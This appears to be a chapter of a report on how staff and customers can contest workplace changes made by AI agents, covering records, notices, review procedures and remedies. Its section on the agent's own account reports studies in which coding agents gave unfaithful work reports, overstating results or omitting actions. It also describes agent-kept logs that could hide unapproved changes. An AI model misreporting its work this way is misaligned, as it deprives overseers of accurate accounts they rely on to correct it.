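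Regulators and other public authorities can act for people who have no contract and could not prove a loss of their own. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and had misled people about safety. Blycha and colleagues describe the case as a test of whether AI providers' safeguards are adequate. But public authorities choose which cases to bring, and few would pursue a months-long case over one Saturday's missing bookings. They also have to show that the company broke a law. Much consumer law does not protect businesses, so a rental firm with two employees may get no more help from it than a large corporation.

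A regulator is most useful when an agent's change costs many people a small amount each. If a new refund procedure wrongly denies $15 to each of 100,000 customers, the company keeps $1.5 million and hardly anyone loses enough to sue. A regulator could recover the money for all of them, but it would first have to discover the pattern, and each customer sees only their own refusal.

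## The notice and records an objector needs

Employees often know as little as those customers. The team with the difficult callers can tell its work has become harder, but not that an agent has adjusted the routing forty times. The coworker whose record an agent moved would probably suspect a colleague. Cursor's users complained about a login policy that did not exist. People can't use a right to a review if they don't know that something changed, that an agent changed it, or whom to ask.

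The coworker needs to know that an agent made the change, because they then have to find out who instructed it and whether it will move another record tomorrow. If staff had the right to make a manager adopt or withdraw a rule written by an agent, they would never use it on a rule they thought a manager had written.

### What public documents cover

Shi and DiFranzo's audit gives some idea of how much writing on agents deals with this problem. They collected 63 public documents released since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They noted whether each document described certain functions clearly, partially or not at all.

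Under the coding rules, a checkpoint counted as clear only if the document described a pause or review before a consequential action. A general promise of a "human in the loop" counted as partial. A model checking its own work did not automatically count as independent validation. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because a retry doesn't repair the effects of the failed attempt.

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
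|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document. Only one document clearly covered contestability, and it was a general work on designing contestable AI rather than an account of an agent. Thirty documents clearly acknowledged effects on people other than the agent's user. Writers on agents often recognize that agents affect other people, but seldom explain what those people can do about a mistake.

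The audit has serious limits. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough technical detail to examine, so the sample is not representative. One person did most of the coding and no second coder checked it independently, which matters because so many entries are "partial". They also looked only at public documents. A paper on how well an agent edits code is unlikely to describe a complaints procedure, but a company using that agent may have a good one in its staff handbook. The audit therefore provides a lot of evidence about what people publish on agents but very little about how many workplaces let staff object.

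### From permission to contestation

Shi and DiFranzo propose following one action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. A failure at any stage can defeat an objection. They apply the stages to a coding agent's work on a repository. The bank example illustrates what each stage would mean for the support worker who objects to the two-minute logout.

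Permission is the authority behind the task. The issue is a request for a shorter logout time, but it may not specify whether the agent is also allowed to change security settings. The agent's login determines only what it can technically edit. The action is the edit that matters, in this case a new time limit that may be one line among hundreds. The trace is the evidence of what happened. Coding agents do best on the trace because version control keeps every edit, although it may not show why a shared file fell within the task.

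The checkpoint is the point where someone can still stop the change. For code this is usually the pull request, which comes too late if the agent's tests have already contacted an outside service or exposed a password. To validate the change, the agent typically runs the project's own tests and interprets the results itself. A test checking that the timer runs out after two minutes would pass. A more independent check might use tests the agent can't alter, or have a person read the edit instead of the agent's summary.

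Reversing a code change is easier than undoing its effects. A developer can restore the ten-minute limit in moments, but that won't help a customer who missed a payment because the page kept closing. The support worker can contest the change by commenting on the pull request if she can see it, but public documents rarely mention a right to an answer, a response time or a remedy, so the bank could have a complete trace of the logout change and still not be obliged to reply to her.

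### The action record

An objector can follow these stages only if a record connects them. Similarly, according to an early draft circulated through the IETF, an internet standards body, audits need to link what the user intended, who delegated the work, what the agent had authority to do and what it did.

Many logs lack the detail an objector needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that notes a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. For a policy change, the equivalent would be an entry reading "returns policy updated" without the old or new text.

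Suppose the shop whose agent began requiring the original packaging for returns had kept a full record of that edit:

| Field | Entry | What an objector can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Change 0412 | Point to the change without having to see the agent's log |
| Authorizing person | The returns manager, who told the agent to reduce losses on returned goods and approved the edit from a one-line summary | Learn who gave the instruction and what the approver saw |
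| Policy version | Version 5 of the shop's rules for agents, which lets managers approve edits to staff instructions | Check whether the manager had the authority to approve it |
| State before and after | "Accept returns within 30 days" became "Accept returns within 30 days in the original packaging" | Apply both versions to her own case |
| People affected | 60 returns staff and all customers returning goods, including those who bought before the edit | Show that she is one of them |
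| Reversibility | Staff can restore the text at once, but must reopen each refused return individually | Argue for a suspension during the review |
| Owner | The head of customer service | Know whom to ask |
| Deadline for objection | 30 days after a person learns of the change | Know how long she has |

Engineers have already proposed several of these fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) would store the approver's identity, the time of approval and the prompt the approver saw. In this case, the prompt would prove that the manager never saw the new text. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that a record should include the whole chain of delegation and a link to the original request, not just the name of the agent that acted. With that link, the team with the difficult callers could find all forty adjustments that came from the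 same instruction.

The list of people affected will never be complete, since some effects appear only later. It should determine who gets a notice, but people left off it should still have the right to object. The deadline for objecting should also allow for late effects. If it ran from the date of each routing adjustment, it would have passed for most of the forty before the team noticed a pattern.

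### Who writes the record

The agent should not be the only source of the record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm that promises that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under an employee's account. But the firm's policy required an approval for that recipient and attachment, and the separate server that issues permissions had none. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's promise.

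Zhao also proves that the agent's own log can never confirm such a promise. If the log lists two approved changes, the agent may have made only those two, or it may have made a third without approval and left it out. The log looks the same either way. A digital signature doesn't solve this, because it protects the entries in the log but can't reveal a missing one. In an experiment Zhao cites, a tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

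An objector can disprove the company's claim with one unapproved change and a complete list of approvals, but the company needs independent evidence covering every change to prove it. For policy edits, the policy library can provide that evidence if it saves every version.

If the record that would settle a claim no longer exists, Zhao would call the claim undecidable, because a missing approval in a damaged log does not prove that nobody approved the change. That is fair to a company that has lost some data, but the company was responsible for keeping the record, so the loss should not stop an objector from getting a review.

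The law does not yet settle what companies must record. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and this requirement will apply to systems used to manage workers from December 2027. But as Zhao points out, the Act does not specify which records would resolve a particular dispute.

### One record, four views

Few people could use the full record, and many shouldn't see it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each group its own view of the same record, under the same identifier, so that later explanations stay tied to the original event. For the packaging rule, the views might look like this:

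| Reader | What the view includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's full log, errors, current status and the substance of any objections | The names of employees who objected |
| Employee who handles returns | Both versions of the instructions, the reason for the change, the owner and the deadline | Customers' details and the agent's technical log |
| Auditor | The full record, including permissions, software versions, the approval screen and any overrides | Personal data that the audit does not need |
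| Customer refused a refund | The packaging requirement, its start date, the agent's part in it, and how to object | Other customers' cases and internal fraud checks |

Leaving out objectors' names protects staff from retaliation, though in a small team the operator may guess who complained. The customer needs the start date to tell whether she bought the goods before the rule existed.

The company decides what goes into each view, so it could leave out anything embarrassing. The reviewer should therefore see the full record and be able to release more of it. European courts already do something similar when a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret.

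### The agent's own account

Two studies from 2026 suggest that an agent's explanation of why it changed something needs checking, even though asking the agent is the quickest way to find out. Both studies use SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, so they support each other less strongly than studies of separate data would.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with logs of what the agents did in thousands of sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions, too many to list in a readable report. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. The comparison was crude, because it reduced everything to six types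 of action, and it does not show that the reports were false. But an agent's report may be least informative when the agent has done something nobody planned, which is when people are especially likely to object.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked individual claims in 435 reports and found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They also examined a separate set of 339 claims from cases where a developer had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted a problem. Of these claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Many were based on real work. For example, one agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version.

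Developers needed an average of four more messages to sort out such a problem. They could question the agent directly and read its code, which a returns clerk usually can't do. The developers had chosen to share their sessions from public projects, so the rates inside companies may differ.

These studies mostly measure what agents report having done. An agent's stated reasons are harder to verify because there is no log of its actual reasons to check them against. Yang and colleagues classed 42 of the 339 claims as faulty technical explanations, including one in which an agent presented a possible cause of silent audio as definite. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research showing that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. *Agent Flight Recorder* records the action the model proposed but not its reasoning.

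The record should keep the agent's explanation, labeled as the agent's own account, because it can help an objector work out what to question. If the agent in the on-call example explains that it ranked engineers by repair time, an engineer knows to ask how it measured repair time. A reviewer should not dismiss an objection just because the agent's account is plausible.

Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a tool that compares a report with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, against 60% for a model given only a simple instruction to find them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried an AI model as a judge, but it accepted 66 of 99 claims as supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A company that relies on such a tool to assess objections should first compare its verdicts with a person's.

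### Explanations that support an objection

An objector rarely has enough evidence to prove that a change was wrong. Huang and Grote require less evidence to start a review of a decision than to overturn it. For a review, "a serious possibility of error" is enough. This lower standard suits agent-made changes because the company holds most of the evidence, and the objector needs a review to get it examined.

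They then consider whether counterfactual explanations can meet that standard. These describe how changing part of the input would have changed the result, such as "the bank would have approved your loan if you earned $5,000 more". They are easy to produce and understand, but many of them are true at once, so the company can choose the one least likely to cause a dispute.

An engineer with 18 nights on call would find it useful to know that she would have had six if the ranking had ignored alerts that cleared by themselves. The company is unlikely to volunteer this, because it hasn't noticed the error. She might instead learn that she would have had six if her repairs had taken longer, which is true but gives her no reason to object.

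Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a rejected job applicant would still have been rejected as a white person or as a man, but would have got an interview as a white man. Checking every combination of *n* characteristics takes 2ⁿ − 1 comparisons, even if each has only one alternative. That is seven for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

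Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the system, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. They would limit the number of questions, because enough answers could expose other people's data or allow someone to copy the model. Inside a company, a union representative with technical support could act as the case worker. Testing an agent this way would mean rerunning its task on a copy of the data with one thing changed. Several runs would be better than one, because the same agent can produce different results from the same instructions.

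Showing people the data about them is often simpler than giving them a counterfactual. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank rejects because its figure for her debts is wrong. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it concerned her debts, but she would spot the mistake immediately if the bank asked her to confirm her record. Similarly, the software company could show each engineer the alerts that count as her repairs. If she found several that she had never touched, that would show a serious possibility of error, which is enough for a review.

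A policy can be bad even when the data behind it are accurate. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) argue that people also need the reasons for the choices behind a system, such as why its designers chose one data source over another. Huang and Grote's narrower account omits much of this, but people need it to dispute a rule that covers a whole team. An engineer might accept that she repairs faults quickly and still object that speed is a poor reason to give her three times as many nights as a slower colleague. Yurrita and colleagues propose such explanations but do not test whether they help people object.

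### When records become surveillance

An agent's logs are also a record of the people who work with it, as the German rule on monitoring devices suggests. The managers who could misuse those logs are often the people an employee would be objecting to.

Surveillance of staff can damage the evidence an objector needs. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Forty-seven said their organization used its records "to monitor or improve staff performance", and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described an "Orwellian feeling" among staff. Another had seen people alter large amounts of information to meet their targets, then change it back after the audit.

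The survey was small, drew on an online panel and did not focus on agents. Its question about performance did not separate monitoring staff from helping them improve. Of the 58 respondents who had seen record-keeping change their organization, 50 considered the changes positive, though people who manage a system may feel differently from those it monitors. Only 18 were concerned about the reuse of records, which suggests many organizations have not thought much about the risk.

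A company can reduce the risk that records of an agent's actions will be used to monitor employees by recording more detail about each change than about the people involved. For example, a customer disputing a change to a packaging rule needs the old and new text and the name of the person who approved the change, but not how many instructions each employee gave the agent that week. The company should also bar the use of these records in performance reviews, and log who reads them so that auditors can check whether the ban is followed.

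Some personal information will remain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the entire task and any personal data the agent retrieved, which makes it attractive to attackers. *aiAuthZ* (2026) partly addresses this with a system that permanently erases the contents of old entries after a set period but keeps proof of each decision and its outcome.

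That protects privacy but puts late objectors at a disadvantage, since they could prove that the agent had permission to edit the returns policy but perhaps not what it changed. The company should therefore keep the contents until the deadline for objections has passed, and longer if someone has objected. Shi and DiFranzo also suggest preserving selected records once a dispute begins, which is less intrusive than keeping everything indefinitely.

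### Choosing which changes to announce

People would stop reading the notices if everyone were told about every change, though that would be the simplest rule. At 1,200 changes in a quarter, each employee would get about 18 notices per working day. If each took a minute to read, a company with 500 employees would spend some 150 hours a day on them. The testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after dozens of approval requests, and notices that demand no response are probably even easier to ignore.

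Notice by materiality means telling people directly about changes that matter to them, such as a new duty, fewer hours or a loss of access. This is the best method for the on-call rota, because each engineer would hear about her extra nights before working them. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what matters. An operator who wants to avoid objections could call a change minor, and an agent may not recognize that a one-line edit has taken away somebody's refund. Fixed triggers would help, such as requiring notice of any change to pay, working hours, discipline or refunds, even if the operator considers it minor.

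A materiality test also fails when a large change is made in small steps. None of the forty routing adjustments would have triggered a notice. A weekly or monthly digest of changes could have revealed the problem if it gave the total effect on each team. Reporting that the team's share of difficult calls had risen from 20% to 55% would be much more useful than listing the forty adjustments. But a monthly digest may arrive after people have already worked the extra nights, so urgent changes still need direct notice.

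Subscriptions let people choose which policies, records or workflows to follow. This suits people who already know what they want to watch, such as a union representative following the rota policy. The finance colleague who understands alert data could also subscribe, even though no materiality rule would identify her as affected. But subscriptions favour people with time and experience. A new employee doesn't know which policies will matter to her, and she can't follow a workflow she has never heard of.

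A company should send direct notices of material changes by default, give every team a digest of cumulative effects, and offer subscriptions as an extra. It should not treat a digest or an unused subscription as proof that someone knew about a change, because people who never noticed the change would then miss the deadline for objecting.

Few customers would read a shop's announcements about its returns procedure, so the most useful time to tell them about a change is when it affects them. When refusing a return, staff could explain that the shop now requires the original packaging, that an AI agent drafted the rule, and that the customer can object by quoting change 0412. This would add little work, since staff would have to explain the refusal anyway.

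## How disputes are decided and changes undone

A change number is useful only if people can quote it to start a review. A full procedure has seven steps: filing, screening, choosing a reviewer, deciding whether to suspend the change, deciding the case, providing a remedy, and correcting whatever led the agent to make the change. Most of these steps already exist for disputes over human decisions. The last step matters more with agents than with people, because an agent can repeat a change within an hour of someone reversing it.

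To illustrate each step, suppose the new on-call rota has been in force for four weeks. One of the ten engineers with extra nights has asked to see the 60 repairs her ranking is based on, and 25 of them are alerts that cleared before she acted on them.

### Filing and screening

She should be able to object in a few lines. The form needs fields for the change she is disputing, how it affects her, what she thinks is wrong and what she wants to happen. If she doesn't know the change number, describing her extra nights should be enough.

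Myers West's survey of social media users about deleted posts also shows how a bad procedure wears people down. As Lyons and colleagues summarize it, some of those who appealed knew they could but were given no instructions. Others got no reply or no resolution, or could not reach a person. An employer could easily make the same mistakes, but it can avoid most of them by acknowledging each objection and giving the reviewer's name and a date for the answer. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), a study of how people report posts, similarly includes some information about who runs the review as one component of a reporting form.

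The form should also leave room for objections to the rule behind a change. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) analysed appeals against content moderation and found that people disputed the decision itself, the aim of moderating content, the use of automation, and the system's inconsistency. A form that accepted only claims of factual error would exclude an engineer who trusts the ranking but thinks speed is a poor way to share out nights. In *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), participants who were asked to design their own appeals wanted representation, better communication and compassion. Some engineers would likewise prefer to have a union representative file for them, or to explain the problem in a conversation.

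A screener then decides how much attention the objection needs, but not whether it is right. Objections to changes that affect working hours, pay, discipline or refunds get a full review, while an objection to a shared folder's new name gets a short one. If several people object to the same change, such as a change to the rota, the screener combines their objections into one review, and all of them should receive the result. An objector who thinks the screener has underrated the stakes should be able to ask someone else to reconsider.

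### How many objections a company can review

Whether an organization has time to review objections depends on a few quantities it can measure. In an invented example, a large company's agents make 1,000 changes a week and people contest 4% of them, or 40. A full review takes 90 minutes, a short review takes 15 minutes, and screening takes 10 minutes. A quarter of the objections have high enough stakes for a full review.

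| Work each week | Full review of every objection | Screening by stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | None | 40 × 10 minutes = 6.7 hours |
| Full reviews | 40 × 90 minutes = 60 hours | 10 × 90 minutes = 15 hours |
| Short reviews | None | 30 × 15 minutes = 7.5 hours |
| Total | 60 hours | 29.2 hours |

Screening cuts the time needed by about half. If a reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on cases, the company needs one reviewer instead of two.

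The time saved by screening depends on how many objections are minor. Screening takes 10 minutes per objection, and each objection that gets a short review instead of a full one saves 75 minutes. Screening therefore wastes time if more than about 87% of objections need a full review. A company whose agents mostly set shifts and pay might be close to that point and should skip screening and give every objection a full review.

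The share of changes that people contest is the least certain figure. If it were 8%, both totals would double. A company should measure this share for a few months before deciding how many reviewers it needs. A low share does not prove that staff are content, because they may not know how to object.

### Choosing a reviewer

The manager who operates the agent should see the objection first, because she knows why she wanted faster repairs and can restore the old rota that afternoon if the mistake is obvious. She should be able to grant an objection but not reject one, because she approved the rota herself and could honestly believe in a faulty ranking.

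If she disagrees with the objection, it should go to someone who did not set the task or approve the change, and who does not report to anyone who did. That person needs the full record, enough technical help to understand it, and the power to reverse the change. For the rota, the head of another engineering team could decide the case with advice from a specialist in working time. A very small employer may have nobody suitable. Andon Market, with three employees, would have to find an outside reviewer, perhaps one it shares with other small firms.

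Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by an algorithm would just repeat the original decision. It may well do so if the reviewing model has the same weaknesses as the agent or reads only the agent's account. Another model can still help with tasks whose results a person can verify, such as matching objections to changes, comparing the old and new text, or checking whether the server that issues permissions recorded an approval.

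A model could also decide low-stakes objections on its own, under the same restriction as the operator. It could grant an objection but would have to refer any it would reject to someone else. A wrongly granted objection to a folder name is easy to correct, because the operator will notice and complain. The company should first test the model on old disputes with known correct results, including some in which the objector wrote text meant to manipulate the model. A person should decide any dispute that affects hours, pay or discipline, or that depends on a judgement of fairness, such as whether fast engineers ought to work more nights, which the alert data cannot determine.

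### What the appeal experiments measured

Several experiments have tested whether people find automated decisions fairer when they can appeal. Their results conflict, and none involved changes made by an AI agent in a workplace.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected. The story had 24 versions, which varied in whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, whether Kim received an explanation, whether a bank employee checked the cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and whether Kim could appeal. Depending on the version, Kim could not appeal, could send objections and new information to the original decision-maker, or could ask a new human reviewer to decide afresh.

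The right to appeal made the process seem fairer, accounting for about 14% of the variation in ratings after allowing for the other factors. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received, but neither they nor the employee's checks had a detectable effect on overall ratings of the process. Even with an appeal, participants did not think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 with an appeal to the original decision-maker and −0.65 with an appeal to a new reviewer.

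The two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly in overall procedural fairness. This seems to contradict earlier work by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, which Lyons and colleagues cite as finding that people consider an appeal to the same decision-maker less fair. But Kim could add information only when appealing to the original decision-maker, so the benefit of being heard may have offset the disadvantage of having the same reviewer. Someone who objects to an agent's change should have both a new reviewer and the chance to add evidence.

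In the content moderation experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues found that none of their appeal designs improved people's views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control, compared with having no appeal. One possible reason for the difference is that their participants experienced an unfavourable decision and wrote appeals, while those in the loan study read about an option open to someone else. People may rate an appeal process more highly when they read about it than when they use it.

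Control over the result may matter more than the chance to complain. According to Lyons and colleagues, a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues gave people "outcome control", the ability to correct or appeal an algorithm's decision, in a task where a group divided something among its members. Participants thought the outcome was fairer as a result. A team sharing a rota is more like this group than like a user facing a social media company. But an engineer who appeals to a reviewer has less control than someone who can correct the result directly.

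A larger and more recent experiment, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), examined whether people value appeals because appeals correct mistakes. In it, 1,919 American job seekers saw eight pairs of hiring systems and said which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who decided, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a person, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent audit for bias.

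| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| A human decides, with help from AI | 27 percentage points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 29 points |
| Appeal to a person after a rejection | 16 points |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 13 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 13 points |
| Independent bias audit | 7 points |

If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should value an appeal more when mistakes are common. But its value hardly changed with the error rate, and the results ruled out a difference of more than three points between the lowest and highest rates. People may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect. However, participants were not told how well the appeal worked, so some may have assumed it would seldom change anything. Wang and colleagues also measured stated choices between hypothetical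 employers, and someone who needs a job may apply to an employer they like less.

The hiring study's large effect for human decision-makers differs from the null result in the loan study, probably in part because the bank employee only checked uncertain cases, while the humans in the hiring study made the final decision. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people read about a city that used either an algorithm alone or an algorithm with a human to find illegal holiday rentals. They considered the combination more capable and more benevolent than the algorithm alone.

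People's preference for human reviewers does not show that humans review better. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people expect a human to be easier to influence and so more likely to decide in their favour. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. An employee who hopes to persuade a sympathetic reviewer is reasonable, but colleagues on the other side of the dispute might prefer one who is hard to persuade.

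Whether people see a decision as fair also depends heavily on whether it favours them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found in a randomized survey that getting a favourable result themselves affected people's ratings more than learning that the algorithm was strongly biased against particular groups. The 30 engineers with fewer nights might therefore call the agent's faulty ranking fair, and the ten might call a sound one unfair, so their opinions wouldn't show whether the alert data were correct.

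A company could check whether its reviewers decide correctly by testing them with planted errors, as auditors can test an audit agent, and by counting the sound changes they wrongly reverse. The share of objections that succeed can't replace these tests, because if reviewers uphold 95% of contested changes, the agents may be very good or the reviewers may be rejecting objections regardless of merit.

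### Suspending a change during the review

The simplest rule is to suspend every contested change until the reviewer decides. Nobody then has to argue about which changes should be suspended, and the operator has a good reason to cooperate quickly. An objector who turns out to be right suffers no further harm while waiting.

The rule also gives every objector a temporary veto. At the invented company, which gets 40 objections a week, two-week reviews would keep about 80 changes on hold at any time. Some would be security fixes, and others would benefit people who had not objected, such as the 30 engineers with fewer nights.

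Suspending only changes that are hard to reverse would put far fewer on hold, about 20 if such changes made up a quarter of the total. Deciding which changes qualify is difficult. It is better to ask whether the company could repair a change's effects than whether an operator could restore the old text. Operators will often point out that they can restore the text in seconds, but this is true of nearly any policy.

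| Contested change | Can the company repair the effects later? | During the review |
|---|---|---|
| The on-call rota | No, because nobody can return a night's sleep | Suspend it |
| Deletion of old customer records | No, if there is no backup | Suspend it |
| The original-packaging rule for returns | Mostly, by paying the refunds it refused | Keep it, and list every customer it affects |
| A security fix that slows one team's software | Yes, and removing it could expose everyone | Keep it |

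Suspending only hard-to-reverse changes is the better default, but an objection to a change in a high-stakes category could trigger an automatic pause of two working days while the screener considers the effects. Without the pause, an agent could delete records before anyone had classified the deletion as hard to reverse. The company should exempt urgent security fixes from the pause.

Research on whether to suspend a contested change during a dispute is scarce. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* reports the nearest example, in which Amazon continued a contested practice while it appealed regulators' fines. If a change stays in force during a dispute, the side that benefits from it has no reason to hurry. A company that refuses a suspension should therefore set a shorter deadline for the review.

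For the rota, the screener restores the equal shares and blocks the agent from editing the policy. If the review takes three weeks, the suspension moves about five nights from the ten engineers to the other 30. That is a small burden, since none of the 30 should have to work more than one extra night. If the reviewer upholds the agent's version, the company can shift those nights back to the ten later in the year.

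### The decision and its reasons

The reviewer hears from the manager, the engineer who objected and a representative of the 30. She then decides three questions. The first is whether the ranking was accurate. The alert data show that it wasn't, because it counted repairs that nobody made. The second is whether the approval was adequate. The manager approved her own request from a summary, which would justify sending the rota back for proper approval even if the ranking were accurate.

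Reasonable people can disagree about whether faster engineers should work more nights at all, and management normally decides this, after any consultation the law requires. If the reviewer imposed the rota she preferred, she would be managing the team without having been appointed to do so. She should reverse the change because the data was false and the approval careless, and leave the manager free to propose a new rota openly.

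She should explain to the engineers in writing what she examined, what she found, and which argument decided the case. The 30 engineers who are about to lose an advantage need this explanation as much as the ten do. If she had rejected the objection, the engineer would need her reasons to decide whether to appeal. One further appeal is enough. It should be limited to new evidence or a serious fault in the review, and the manager should be able to appeal too.

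The company should also let staff read past decisions, with the objectors' names removed. A second team with the same complaint could then cite the rota decision, and a reviewer who reached the opposite result would have to explain why.

### Rollback, compensation and correcting the agent

Rolling back a change does not make up for the harm it has already done, and that harm calls for compensation. In 2020 British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, which universities use for admission. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* classes their corrected grades as a restoration. A corrected grade could still come too late for a student whose university place had gone to someone else.

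Jake Moffatt had already taken the flights, so Air Canada had nothing to restore and paid him compensation, the only remedy left.

The ten engineers need both remedies. Restoring the old policy ends their extra nights, but in the four weeks before the suspension they covered 14 of 28 nights, when an equal share would have been seven. The company could equalize the year's totals at no cost to itself by having the other 30 take seven of the ten engineers' coming nights, but those colleagues would have to rearrange their schedules because of a mistake by a manager and her agent. Giving the ten paid time off would put the cost on the company instead.

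The manager's instruction to reduce repair times is still in place, and the agent could follow it to a similar rota next week. Correcting the cause takes several changes:

- The agent stops counting alerts that cleared by themselves, and someone deletes the old ranking from its memory.
- The agent's permissions cap how unequal the nights may become.
- Someone searches for other uses of the ranking, such as in performance reviews.
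- An engineer runs the corrected agent several times on a copy of the data to see what it now proposes.

The reviewer should name a person to complete this work and set a date to check it. If the agent later makes substantially the same change, the engineer should be able to reopen her case without filing a new one.

### Why so many wins are partial

Organizations often stop before this final correction. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* examines 43 public disputes over AI and identifies four groups of objectors. Individuals usually complained or sued after a personal loss. Public-interest groups supported them or contested harms spread across many people. Unions, professional bodies and groups of employees often acted earlier. Some regulators also objected because they had too little power to enforce their own decisions.

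The organizations responded in six ways. Several examples come from Arkansas and Idaho, where state agencies used algorithms to set home-care hours or budgets under Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes.

| Response | Example | What an internal procedure can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the hiring decisions | Name an owner for every change in advance |
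| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some people had gained hours, although nearly half had large cuts | Examine the effect on everyone, including the worst affected |
| Restricting challenges | Arkansas argued that people had to finish its own appeals before going to court, and lost | Let people use unions, regulators and courts at any time |
| Defending the system | Arkansas called its algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors | Judge the contested change, not the agent's average performance |
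| Withholding information | Idaho claimed that its budget formula was a trade secret | Give the reviewer the full record |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the algorithm | Make correction of the cause part of the decision, with a deadline |

Some of these responses can be legitimate. A supplier may have had no part in a decision, and an algorithm may be more consistent than the people it replaced. A reviewer has to test such claims against the evidence, as she would test the objector's.

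Wins were often partial because paying one person costs less than changing a system that the organization wants to keep. Arkansas gave people back pay but refused an audit. In Idaho, a 2017 settlement with people who had lost benefits required a new system, but the state still had not fully carried out the settlement in 2026. Character.AI, by contrast, changed its service first, restricting chats for minors before any of the individual lawsuits brought by families had ended.

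Four disputes ended within the year they began, including the one over A-level grades and one over a chatbot that gave harmful advice to people with eating disorders. In each, the harm was immediate, the responsible organization was obvious, and an alternative was easy to adopt. The rota dispute has all three features, and its alternative is the old policy, which is ready to use. The team with the difficult callers has a harder case because the harm built up over forty adjustments and the company may have no better routing plan to return to.

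The study drew on news reports, earlier research and a database of AI incidents, which the researchers searched for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit". It therefore covers conflicts that became public, often after a quieter complaint had failed. It cannot show how often organizations settle objections internally, and companies with good procedures would rarely appear in it.

### A dedicated office for complaints about AI

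Brookings' *Organizations will need AI and robot relations departments* (2026) proposes a new department to deal with problems between staff and AI systems. Its work would include handling complaints that algorithms are unfair and that job descriptions and pay no longer match people's work. Darrell West, who made the proposal, told Dunham (*Problem with your AI coworker?*, 2026) that the department could be part of human resources or separate. Its staff would need to understand AI systems and know how to deal with frustrated or upset people.

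A single office would help people who can't tell what kind of problem they have. The engineer with extra nights could go there without knowing whether to blame the software, the policy or her manager. The office could find the change number, help her write the objection and remind the reviewer of the deadline. Existing HR departments may struggle to do this alone. Dunham cites a survey of 4,583 HR professionals in which 52% named new HR technology among the things they felt least prepared to implement.

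The proposal would also have the department address "human resistance to technological change" and help decide which tasks to automate, which conflicts with handling complaints. Staff who have to promote an agent may come to see objections as resistance to overcome. Training and complaints therefore need separate staff, and the complaints staff should not report to whoever is responsible for getting employees to use AI.

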